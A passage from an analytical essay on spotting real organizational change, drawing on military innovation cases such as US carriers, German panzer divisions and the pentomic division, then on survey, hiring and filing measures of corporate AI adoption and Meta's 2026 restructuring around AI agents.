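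Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives officers the main role. In his account, peacetime change begins when senior officers who rose by the traditional route become convinced that the security environment has changed. They then create "a new promotion pathway for junior officers practicing a new way of war" (quoted in Hundley). Without one, officers who specialize in the new weapon have to abandon it or give up hope of promotion, and the old specialists will still be in charge when war comes. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* classes Posen's theory as top-down and Rosen's as bottom-up, though Rosen's also starts near the top. If Rosen is right, promotion lists are worth checking for signs of this kind of change.

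Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a country needs enough money to buy or build the technology and enough organizational capital, meaning the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A rich country with rigid armed forces may therefore fall behind a poorer one when the innovation is cheap but disruptive. An observer should compare the changes an innovation requires with those each organization is able to make, though that ability is hard to measure. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used age as an indicator of flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better one.

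Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, turned ideas like Posen's and Rosen's into a checklist for US Army intelligence. They applied it to Israel's forces from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam's army in the late 1960s, and Paraguay's army in the Chaco War of 1932–1935 against Bolivia. All three had senior officers who championed new methods, and career paths open to reformers. Neither a recent failure nor civilian intervention was necessary for innovation.

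The Chaco War also shows that an enemy can misread a sign. Paraguay's army planned to fight far forward with small, mobile infantry units, with trench mortars for fire support. The Bolivians knew that Paraguay was buying the mortars and had not fortified the Paraguay River, where they expected it to make its last stand, but they thought it had chosen mortars because it could afford nothing better. Bolivia lost the whole Chaco despite having tanks, command of the air and nearly three times Paraguay's population.

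### Aviators in command of carriers

Congress created the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in July 1921, eight months before the Navy had an aircraft carrier. The bureau took charge of designing, building and repairing naval aircraft, and could make recommendations about training and about which officers to assign to aviation. The law required its chief and at least 70 percent of its officers to be pilots or observers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, the bureau also worked to give aviators sustainable and attractive careers. Its first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, had traditional credentials of the kind Rosen describes. He had commanded the battleship *Mississippi* after the First World War, according to a separate Naval History and Heritage Command account, and he qualified as an observer in 1922.

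Aviators still had poor prospects of command. Congress changed that with an act of 24 June 1926 (summarized in a HistoryCentral chronology). The act allowed only naval aviators to command air stations, flight schools and tactical flying units, and only aviators or qualified observers to command carriers. It also set up a five-year program to bring the Navy to 1,000 useful aircraft. The rule on carrier command was therefore law by 1926, earlier than the mid-1930s date Hundley gives. Van Tol (1997), a Navy commander, credits the legislation with creating career paths in aviation.

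Few aviators were senior enough to command a large ship, so some older officers learned to fly. Ernest King qualified in 1927 at 48, and William Halsey in 1935 at 52. Their decisions were a sign that they expected carriers to matter, because captains that age would hardly have gone to flight school otherwise.

Moffett's bureau wanted aircraft to scout for battleships, help aim their guns and protect them from air attack, not to replace them. In a 1929 fleet exercise, however, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main force with one cruiser, came within 150 miles of the Panama Canal and launched 66 planes in a mock raid that theoretically destroyed the locks. Carrier task forces took part in most of the fleet exercises that followed. Hundley adds that the Navy could afford them only because the Roosevelt administration began raising spending in 1934 to stimulate the economy.

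By December 1941 the Navy had seven carriers, but its thinking still centered on a decisive battle between surface fleets, according to Military Strategy Magazine. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor put most of the Pacific battleships out of action, and the carriers had to fight without them. After the carriers won the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Navy ended its battleship program, according to another article in the magazine. By then, sixteen years after the act, its effects had reached the captains but not yet all the admirals. Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, the two admirals in charge of the American carriers at Midway, were not aviators.

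Britain carried out the first carrier air raid in 1914, and at the end of the First World War the Royal Navy had nearly a dozen carriers of various kinds when no other navy had any. Yet in 1939 a first-line British carrier held only 24 to 30 aircraft, while American and Japanese carriers held 80 to 100. Hundley attributes this to the British keeping all their aircraft below deck instead of parking many of them on the flight deck, though their ships were also somewhat smaller.

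Careers were probably part of the reason too. In April 1918 Britain merged its army and naval air services into the RAF, the first independent air force of any major power. The merger moved most of the Royal Navy's experienced aviators into the RAF, so few were left to become the admirals of the 1930s. Yet someone comparing organization charts in 1918 would have ranked Britain first in the world for taking aviation seriously.

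### Tanks in Germany and Britain

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, so the German army wrote its doctrine for mobile warfare before it had the weapons. Under General Hans von Seeckt, who led it until 1926, the army planned for different arms to fight together and for officers at every level to act on their own judgment. Over the next ten years it developed tanks, radios and dive bombers to suit this doctrine. In October 1935 it formed its first three panzer divisions, which combined tanks with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and supply troops.

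These divisions were a small part of the army. Germany attacked Poland in September 1939 with six panzer divisions, four light divisions and 48 ordinary infantry divisions. In May 1940 it attacked in the west with ten panzer divisions and 126 infantry divisions, and France fell in six weeks. The National Interest article describes British and French armored forces as roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and Hundley thinks the French had more and better tanks.

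France had formed a mechanized cavalry division by 1935, about as early as Germany formed its first panzer divisions, so Hundley isn't quite right that the French spread their tanks more or less equally among all their divisions. An observer counting new armored units would have had trouble telling the two countries apart. Their doctrines differed much more, since the French expected to fight a defensive war and used most of their tanks to give infantry mobile fire support.

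Britain had tried something similar before either of them. In 1927 its army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, with tanks, armored cars, motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. Hundley describes an armored force advancing 25 miles and wrecking the defenders' position during maneuvers there, which he dates to 1926. The army dissolved the force after the 1928 training season. It had built the force from existing units under an infantry colonel, so no regiment gave up anything permanently to create it or lost much when it ended.

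The traditional regiments stood to lose a great deal from a permanent armored force. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known British advocates of the tank, wanted to rebuild the army around all-tank units. Their increasingly strident arguments probably hardened the opposition. Hundley quotes the historians Williamson Murray and Barry Watts, who wrote that the experiments turned into a "we versus them" contest between old and new.

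The careers of two tank officers show the difference between the German and British armies. Heinz Guderian was a colonel when he took command of one of the first three panzer divisions in 1935, and he had risen three ranks by the end of 1938. Percy Hobart commanded Britain's tank brigade in the 1930s and then trained an armored division in Egypt, but his superiors pushed him into retirement, and in the summer of 1940 he was a lance corporal in the Home Guard, Britain's part-time volunteer force.

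The British force was a poor predictor of how the British army would fight in 1940, but it was a correct warning, thirteen years ahead, of armored warfare in general. According to Hundley, German observers took the idea home. Similarly, the United States did more than the Soviet Union to build the weapons described by the Soviet theorists whom Marshall's office read in the 1970s. Business process reengineering also predicted national productivity better than it predicted results at any one company. A forecaster therefore needs to decide whether a sign is evidence about the organization that shows it or about the technology.

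### The pentomic division

Between 1956 and 1958 the US Army reorganized all its infantry and airborne divisions for nuclear war. Each division had consisted of three regiments divided into battalions. The new "pentomic" division (from *penta*, five, and *atomic*) had five battle groups instead. These were supposed to spread out so that one nuclear weapon could not destroy more than one of them, then gather quickly to attack. The division had its own rockets and howitzers that could fire nuclear warheads.

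The pentomic division in 1957 looked more likely to succeed than the carrier had in 1926, by most of the measures in Posen's theory and half of those in Rosen's. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, had the traditional credentials that Rosen looks for, having commanded the 101st Airborne Division in the Second World War. The Soviet threat was severe, and President Eisenhower's nuclear strategy put heavy civilian pressure on the Army to change. The weapons existed, and the reorganization covered a far larger share of the Army than the panzer divisions ever did of Germany's.

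The pentomic division lasted only a few years. Commanders found five battle groups too many to control, their radios lacked the range for such dispersed units, and the Army had too few armored carriers to move them. In 1961 President Kennedy approved a new design that brought back battalions under brigades, and the Army converted its divisions between 1962 and 1964. Nobody knows how pentomic divisions would have done in a nuclear war, but their adoption was a misleading sign that the Army would organize itself around nuclear battlefields for the long term.

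Taylor also wanted a division with nuclear weapons because it would give the Army a claim to a share of the nuclear mission. Eisenhower was cutting the Army's budget while favoring the Air Force's nuclear bombers. Under the new structure, a colonel commanded each battle group and captains commanded the companies inside it, so infantry lieutenant colonels lost the battalion commands they needed for promotion.

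### Signs that separated success from failure

| Case | Main sign | New path to senior command? | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carriers | Bureau of Aeronautics, 1921; command rule, 1926 | Yes, by law | Victory at Midway, June 1942 | 21 and 16 years |
| German tanks | First panzer divisions, October 1935 | Yes | Defeat of France, May–June 1940 | Under 5 years |
| British tanks | Experimental Mechanized Force, 1927 | No | Dissolved after the 1928 season | None; the sign faded |
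| US pentomic divisions | Reorganization of 1956–58 | No; infantry lost battalion commands | Replaced from 1962 | None; false alarm |

The lead times overstate how long each organization needed to become good at the new kind of war, because they measure the interval between a reorganization and its test. Each of the first two ends at a battle, and politics determined when that battle came. If Japan had attacked in 1936, the lead for carriers might have been ten years, or the carriers might not have been ready.

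New units appeared in all four cases, so within this small group their presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a forecaster distinguish success from failure. The scale of reorganization would mislead a forecaster, because the pentomic reorganization was the most thorough of the four and it failed. Hundley found that successful new units usually begin as additions to an otherwise unchanged force and replace older units only after they have proved themselves in battle.

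Reorganizing before the equipment was ready doesn't separate the cases either. The Bureau of Aeronautics existed before the first American carrier, Germany developed its tank doctrine before it had the tanks, and the US Army formed pentomic divisions before it had the radios they needed. These cases are a partial exception to the hypothesis that reorganization follows capability. Armed forces can't wait until a weapon is proven, because an enemy may be using it by then.

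An observer can learn more from an exercise by looking at what happened afterwards. The British maneuvers were as impressive as the *Saratoga*'s raid, but the U.S. Navy kept testing carriers for another decade, while the British army broke up the force that had done so well. No exercise could show how the pentomic division's troops would behave after a nuclear strike, so the U.S. Army could correct only the faults that appeared in ordinary training.

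Recurring funding shows the same pattern. American carriers had funding from a five-year aircraft program and then from the larger budgets of the 1930s, and the panzer divisions had funding from German rearmament. The Experimental Mechanized Force was assembled from borrowed units in an army whose budget was shrinking. The pentomic division is harder to classify because the Army bought nuclear weapons for it but not enough of the radios and vehicles it needed to work. Both successes came when military spending was rising generally, so a forecaster would need to know whether the new arm's share of spending was growing, not just whether it had money.

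Promotion paths separate the four cases most clearly, perhaps because a service is unlikely to change them for show. A general can rename every division in an army without ending anyone's career, but giving carrier commands to aviators takes them away from officers who have spent twenty years learning gunnery. A change in promotion paths is also easy to date when it is made by law. But it isn't strictly necessary for using a new weapon successfully. Japan's navy promised Naval Academy graduates promotion as far as captain, which limited how many aviators it could bring in as officers. The admiral who led its carriers to Pearl Harbor, Chuichi Nagumo, was a torpedo specialist. The attack succeeded, though the shortage of aviators hurt Japan later in the war.

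### The missing failures

Most research on military innovation begins with innovations that worked. The main cases in Horowitz's book are carrier warfare, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism, all of which changed how people fight. Isaacson and colleagues acknowledged that their three cases were all successes and called for studies of failure. Their result for career paths, three out of three, therefore estimates the hit rate from a tiny sample and can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

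Leaving out failed reorganizations could change a forecast substantially. Suppose that ten reorganizations succeed and ten fail, and that nine of the successes opened a new path to senior command. If two of the failures also did, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and a reorganization with such a path has an 82 percent chance of success. If eight of the failures did, the ratio is only about 1.1 and the chance is 53 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent. A study of only the ten successes would produce the same findings in both cases.

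Hundley thought there were probably as many failed military revolutions as successful ones, but this was a rough judgment, not a count. Several of his failures are devices that didn't work well enough, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, and these tell a forecaster little about reorganizations. An innovation can also be counted as a failure only because it was judged too early. Hundley included laser weapons, though he cautioned that it was too soon to tell, and in 2014 the US Navy put one on a ship in the Persian Gulf.

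The Bureau of Aeronautics also had a failure that accounts of carrier aviation often leave out. Moffett championed rigid airships as well as carriers. The Navy commissioned the *Akron* in 1931 and the *Macon* in 1933, both able to launch and recover small airplanes in flight, and built bases for them on both coasts. Its airships had years of funding and a place in fleet exercises, and the Navy counted the officers who flew them as naval aviators. The *Akron* crashed off New Jersey in April 1933, killing Moffett and 72 others, the *Macon* was lost off California in 1935, and the Navy never built another. From the signs that distinguish carriers from pentomic divisions, an observer in 1931 could have concluded that the Navy was serious about aviation, but not which kind of aircraft would succeed.

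## Choosing and measuring signs of reorganization in companies

The rule on carrier command was public because Congress wrote it into law, but a company usually has no duty to disclose that it has let software approve payments or removed a layer of managers from a department. Forecasters therefore have to look for traces of reorganization in surveys, payment records, job advertisements, résumés and annual reports. Most of these sources give better evidence of which firms use AI than of which have changed how they work.

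### What the Census Bureau asks

The widest American source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses covers nonfarm employers of every size. The Bureau divides the sample into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks.

In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 percent. A forecaster who missed the new wording would have thought adoption had nearly doubled in a few weeks.

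The rate has kept rising since then. It was 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rate averaged 40.7 percent over six surveys among firms with at least 250 employees. It also reports that the Bureau has violated the September 2026 executive order promoting the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. If the Bureau put that term into its question, the series would probably break a second time.

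All these figures measure adoption, so a restaurant owner who asked a chatbot to describe a dish last week counts as much as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department. To learn more, the Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions. It ran the second supplement from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 and published the results three months later (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

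*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. The first supplement, two years earlier, had a rate of about 16 percent. The Bureau weights the answers to match the country's businesses by state, industry and size, but this can't remove the bias if firms keen on AI were more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

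In the second supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most users (57 percent) reported AI in three or fewer of the fifteen functions the Bureau listed, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of users said that AI only helped their staff with existing tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. The number of functions is an imperfect measure of integration. Travelers, for example, could have redesigned its whole claims operation around AI and reported only one function, customer service.

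### Firms that changed something

Few AI users in the first supplement had reorganized. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that 50.5 percent of users had made no changes in the previous six months in order to use AI. While 20.8 percent had trained their staff and 19.7 percent had developed new workflows, only 8 percent had changed how they collected or managed data, and 2 percent had hired people trained in AI. Since about 5 percent of firms used AI at the time, those with new workflows made up roughly 1 percent of American businesses.

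The Bureau asked about such changes again in the second supplement, but the two shares are not directly comparable because the definition of AI use had widened. By then, a firm that used AI only for bookkeeping counted as a user, and it had probably needed few changes. The share of users with new workflows could therefore fall even as the number of firms with new workflows grew. With 18 percent of firms using AI, about as many firms would have new workflows as in 2024 if only 6 percent of users had them.

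"New workflows" is also vague, and could cover anything from a shared list of prompts to a rebuilt department. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Core with Supplemental AI Content* (2024), a draft of the second questionnaire, lists seven kinds of change a firm might make to use AI. They include training, hiring, cloud services and data practices, but not removing a layer of management or letting software approve decisions. The draft also asks whether the business permanently closed a location, but not whether AI was a factor. So the survey covers hiring and some spending, but almost nothing about structure or decision rights.

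The answers about operational changes were still informative. The Bureau also asked how AI had affected each firm's total employment over six months. In the second supplement, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, 2.3 percent an increase and 95.7 percent no change, almost the same as two years before. The draft questionnaire includes this question only for AI users, so the 2 percent is probably a share of users, not all firms. If so, about one business in 280 had cut jobs because of AI.

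*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses regressions to test which kinds of AI use went with these cuts, holding other measures constant. Firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report a decrease, and so were firms that had invested more in changing their operations. Once the regressions accounted for both, how widely workers used AI in their own tasks made no significant difference. John Haltiwanger of the University of Maryland, one of the economists behind both Census papers, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the few businesses with falling employment were the ones making "big-time organizational changes."

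This is the best evidence so far that organizational signs provide information beyond figures on AI use. Among firms with equally enthusiastic staff, those that have also spread AI across their departments and invested in new ways of working are more likely to have cut jobs. Firms with broader AI use also tended to report better business performance, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they were mostly struggling companies using AI as an excuse for the cuts.

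But the result is based on few cases. If 18 percent of the 117,000 respondents used AI and 2 percent of those cut jobs, only about 400 firms reported a cut. The Bureau also asked about the changes and the cuts in one questionnaire covering the same six months, so the answers can't show which came first. A forecaster should treat operational change as a coincident indicator of job cuts until someone shows that it leads them. The Bureau may be able to show this, because it surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks for a year and asks each time whether they have added or lost employees.

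### Do firms do what they expect to do?

The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI six months later, so their forecasts can be tested directly, which is rare for a forward-looking measure. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, shifted the expected rate forward by six months and compared it with actual use. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend. Actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025, about when the firms had said it would.

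The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the firms were also roughly right about the level of AI use. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it.

One correctly predicted turn could easily be luck, as Moore's calculations for business cycle indicators showed. Two more comparisons add a little evidence. In February 2024, firms' answers implied that 6.6 percent would be using AI by early fall, and the actual rate that October was about 6 percent. In late April 2026, 23.0 percent expected to use AI within six months (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*), and by early October 24.6 percent did. The errors are small and go in both directions, so firms don't seem to habitually exaggerate their plans.

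Firms' expectations predicted adoption well, but a firm can adopt AI by buying a subscription, while reorganization takes longer and can fail. Among firms that expected in early 2024 to use AI within six months, 37.6 percent expected to develop new workflows, nearly double the share of existing users that had done so, but no one has checked how many of them did.

Predictions about jobs look less reliable. In the same supplement, 6.1 percent of prospective users expected AI to reduce their employment within six months, but only 2.0 percent reported a reduction when the Bureau next asked, nearly two years later. The comparison is loose because the two periods differ. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment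 or productivity at their firms in the past three years. For the next three, the executives predicted on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, whereas employees expected employment to rise. Forecasters can give considerable weight to a company's plan to use AI, but should wait for evidence before believing the company's estimate of the effects.

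### Why adoption surveys disagree

Newspapers have reported American adoption rates from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent for about the same date. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
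| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Share of workers at firms using large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Share of workers at firms using any AI | 78% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but account for 56 percent of employment. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9 percent as a share of firms and 56 percent when weighted by employment.

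Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only part of the gap. The mix of companies in each survey also matters. About 1,000 firms respond to the Atlanta Fed's survey, and more than a quarter of them have at least 250 employees. Haltiwanger and his colleagues found adoption rates of 50 to 70 percent among larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, close to the rates in the Federal Reserve surveys.

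Survey answers also depend on who fills in the form. The Census questionnaire may reach someone in accounting who doesn't know what the engineers are using. At the end of 2025, 10 or 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know". In the first supplement, firms that gave this answer were larger on average than those that reported using AI. The Bureau's figures are therefore weakest for big companies, where a reorganization would affect the most people. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests that they may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. He also thinks that Census respondents may have learned from the older, narrower question to count only substantial uses.

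Payment records avoid some of these problems because they show what firms bought without relying on survey answers. JPMorganChase used its customers' transactions to track small businesses' payments to AI services from 2019 through 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but this figure appears to describe customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, rather than all American businesses. Payment records also leave out free tools and can't show whether anyone uses what the firm bought.

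Surveys can show whether ordinary employees are able to explain their company's plan for AI. This may be a better sign than whether the chief executive can explain it, because it would be hard for a company to fake. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American workers, in which the share of frequent AI users rose from under 10 percent in 2023 to over 27 percent in early 2026. In earlier work cited by Yu and colleagues, Makridis found that workers who clearly understood their employer's plan for AI were more likely to use AI often.

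Forecasters need consistent measurement more than an exact adoption rate. They can follow any one of these series over time, as long as the question and the sample stay the same. But even a perfectly measured adoption rate would not show how much AI is changing firms. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of firms used AI and hardly any had noticed an effect. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, likewise reads its figures as implying limited transformative effects so far at most firms that have adopted AI. It has now added questions on how extensively firms use AI and what share of their employees use it.

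### Job advertisements and résumés

A company that reorganizes usually has to hire, and its job advertisements appear before the new employees start. Economists have combined such advertisements with work histories from online résumés to study how firms change as they adopt AI.

Tania Babina and her co-authors studied firms that invested in AI during the 2010s, measuring investment by how many workers with AI skills each firm employed. These firms developed flatter hierarchies, with a larger share of junior employees and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. In a 2025 paper on generative AI, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Their senior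 employment kept growing.

Junior staffing grew at the firms that adopted AI in the 2010s but shrank at those that adopted generative AI, so a forecaster relying on the earlier pattern would have misread the later firms. Both results may well be right, because the earlier systems needed people to build and run them, while generative AI can do some of the work that firms used to give beginners. A better sign of reorganization may therefore be a marked change in the mix of senior and junior jobs, in either direction. The fall in junior hiring also began just after technology companies ended their pandemic hiring boom, so AI may not explain all of it.

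Job advertisements for AI specialists miss most firms that use AI. In the first Census supplement, ten times as many firms using AI had trained existing staff as had hired people with AI training. A firm that advertises for an integrator is probably more serious about AI than the average user, so this sign may be informative when it appears, even if it identifies few users. But an advertisement costs very little, and a company can leave one up for months without hiring anybody.

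National totals are even less informative. The Federal Reserve (2026) looked for effects of AI in job postings and concluded that if AI had sharply reduced demand for some occupations, firms had so far made up for it by advertising other jobs. A reorganization would look roughly like this in national totals, with the number of postings staying flat while the kinds of jobs change. Comparing the jobs a firm advertises now with those it advertised two years ago is therefore more useful.

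### Annual reports of the largest companies

American public companies must describe their business every year in a filing called a 10-K, and the law forbids materially false statements in it. Yu and colleagues used these filings to score 510 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 between 2016 and 2025. They extracted the paragraphs that mentioned AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate each company from 1 to 5. A 3 meant AI was part of particular products or processes. A 4 required the company to use AI in production and state the financial results it expected from it. A 5 required AI to be central to the company's strategy and embedded across the business.

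In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. The combined share was 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies accounted for about two-thirds of the scores of 5, so only about 4 percent of all other companies scored 5.

Yu and colleagues checked their scores against two other sources. Industries with high average scores also tended to have high adoption rates in the Census survey (a correlation of 0.76) and in Ramp's payment data for 2025 (0.87). These correlations support the ranking of industries, but they don't show that the score is right for any particular company or that it measures reorganization.

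Some of the examples give reasons to doubt the scores. Meta scored 5 for a passage mostly about the AI in its feeds and advertising tools, which is better evidence about its products than about how its staff work. FedEx scored 4 for a passage that said AI was "creating new opportunities" for efficiency and that the company was still testing driverless handling of large packages, which sounds more like a pilot than production. A company-wide score can also hide a redesigned department. No insurer scored 5 in 2025, although the index includes Travelers.

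The scores had no significant association with revenue per employee, the study's measure of productivity. But among technology companies, profit margins averaged 14.4 percent at score 1, 12.4 percent at score 3 and 17.4 percent at score 5, a pattern Yu and colleagues describe as a J-curve. These averages compare different companies, though, and profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI.

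It is too early to count the productivity result against reorganization as a leading indicator, because most of the high scores date from 2023 or later. If AI takes five to seven years to raise productivity, as computers did, companies that reached a 4 or 5 in 2023 should pull ahead in revenue per employee between 2028 and 2030. If they haven't by 2030, either the score doesn't measure real integration or integration doesn't raise productivity, and in both cases forecasters should stop using the score.

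### Comparing the signs

Statisticians have to decide what to ask before they know which changes will matter. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-checkout lanes. The Census Bureau added a question about them to its 2017 census of businesses because it expected them to become universal in supermarkets, but some chains then removed them, and Amazon opened stores without any checkout. The paper recommends using both quick, simple surveys to catch rapid adoption and slower, detailed ones to study what firms changed. The detailed surveys can be very slow. For example, the data behind McElheran's 2025 results predate ChatGPT.

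All these sources are also poor at detecting firms that never need to reorganize because they began with AI. The Census survey leaves out businesses without employees, and Haltiwanger reports a dramatic rise in applications to start businesses that will probably have no employees. He and his colleagues are investigating whether AI now does the work of support staff these founders would once have hired.

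Speed and reliability tend to pull in opposite directions. An advertisement is visible within days and proves little, while a change in the mix of senior and junior staff takes months to show up in résumés but is expensive to fake. Firms have little reason to exaggerate to the Census Bureau, which must by law keep their answers confidential, but for the same reason outsiders can't use the survey to judge any one company. The most useful improvement would be for the Bureau to ask about operational changes every year and to add a question on which decisions AI may now make without a person's approval. For the signs available today, the table runs from the fastest to the slowest:

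| Sign | How soon outsiders can see it | Coverage | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for AI integrators | Days | Narrow: most AI users don't hire specialists | Easy |
| AI use and six-month plans, Census survey | Weeks | Widest: all nonfarm employers, though few respond | Easy, but firms gain little by it |
| Payments to AI vendors | Weeks to months | Medium: customers of one bank or card company | Hard, but shows only a purchase |
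| New workflows and other operational changes, Census supplements | About three months, in the two years the Bureau asked | Widest, with the same low response | Easy, but firms gain little by it |
| Changed mix of senior and junior staff, from résumés | Months | Medium: mostly office and professional jobs | Hard |
| AI as a core part of the business, from annual reports | Up to 14 months | Narrow: about 500 large companies | Medium: the law forbids false statements but not vague ones |

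## Telling lasting reorganizations from premature and ceremonial ones

An expensive reorganization shows that a company is serious about what it announces, but the company may still be wrong. In May 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, laid off about a tenth of its workforce and moved thousands of other employees into AI work, and few organizational signs cost more than that. Yet Meta dropped its plan for a second round of layoffs the night before the first, and by September it was asking some engineers whether they wanted to be managers again.

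A reorganization can mislead a forecaster in three ways. In a ceremonial reorganization, a company changes its formal structure to look modern or satisfy outsiders, but daily work stays the same. In a premature one, the company does change how it works, but relies on AI that doesn't work well enough yet. In a mislabeled one, the company cuts costs for other reasons and says that AI made the cuts possible. A reorganization can have more than one of these faults.

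### Ceremony and imitation

In a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many departments, titles and procedures exist because people expect a proper organization to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes it easier to attract money and trust. When the expected structure gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let employees carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also predicted that such organizations would avoid inspecting their results closely, since that would expose the gap. A chief AI officer with no budget and no targets would fit this description of ceremonial structure well.

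Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organizations in the same field become so alike. One of their answers was that managers copy organizations that seem to be succeeding. They expected this imitation to be strongest when managers don't understand a technology well or aren't sure what they want from it.

A reorganization becomes less informative as more companies copy it. In a 1983 study, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Early on, a city's own characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the rules. Later they did not, because by then any respectable city was expected to have them. If AI divisions spread in the same way, the fiftieth insurer to create one gives a forecaster much less information than the first. Ten companies that copied the same model are also much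 weaker evidence than ten that arrived at it independently.

But copying can lead to real change. Japanese cotton spinners copied American factories and kept pace with them. Meta's reorganization also began with imitation, and it was not ceremonial.

### Project OT

In 2025 Meta executives visited Asia and admired start-ups that had built their organization charts around AI, according to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* describes Meta's subsequent pilot of the approach with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of the usual six-month planning cycle. By October Meta was encouraging other teams to do the same through an internal "AI-Native Playbook".

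In January 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up a much larger plan at a retreat in Hawaii. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed it in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based partly on internal documents. Under Project OT (Organization Transformation), AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise them. These agents would be close to the drop-in remote workers that Aschenbrenner predicted.

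Meta executives explored scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60 percent. One human resources executive projected cuts at least as large as the roughly 25 percent Meta had made three years earlier. The layoffs would come in two waves, in May and November. Meta later confirmed that the project existed but said it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta planned to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people, all titled "builder". One unit head would oversee 30 to 50 of them, with no middle managers. By June, at least 11 units had adopted pods.

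On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta laid off about 8,000 people the next day and moved 7,000 others into AI roles that same week. Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt, some investors were questioning the spending on AI, and Meta's own data suggested the agents were falling short.

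Code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen 220 percent in a year, but changes that reached users had risen only 36 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of work. A 36 percent gain is large for a company whose headcount had barely changed, but it is far too small for the plan. If a team of ten shrinks to four, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much to keep output level. A gain of 36 percent per person would support a cut of about 26 percent, assuming no loss of quality. But major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent, and employees spent 70 percent more time resolving them.

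### What an outsider would have inferred in May

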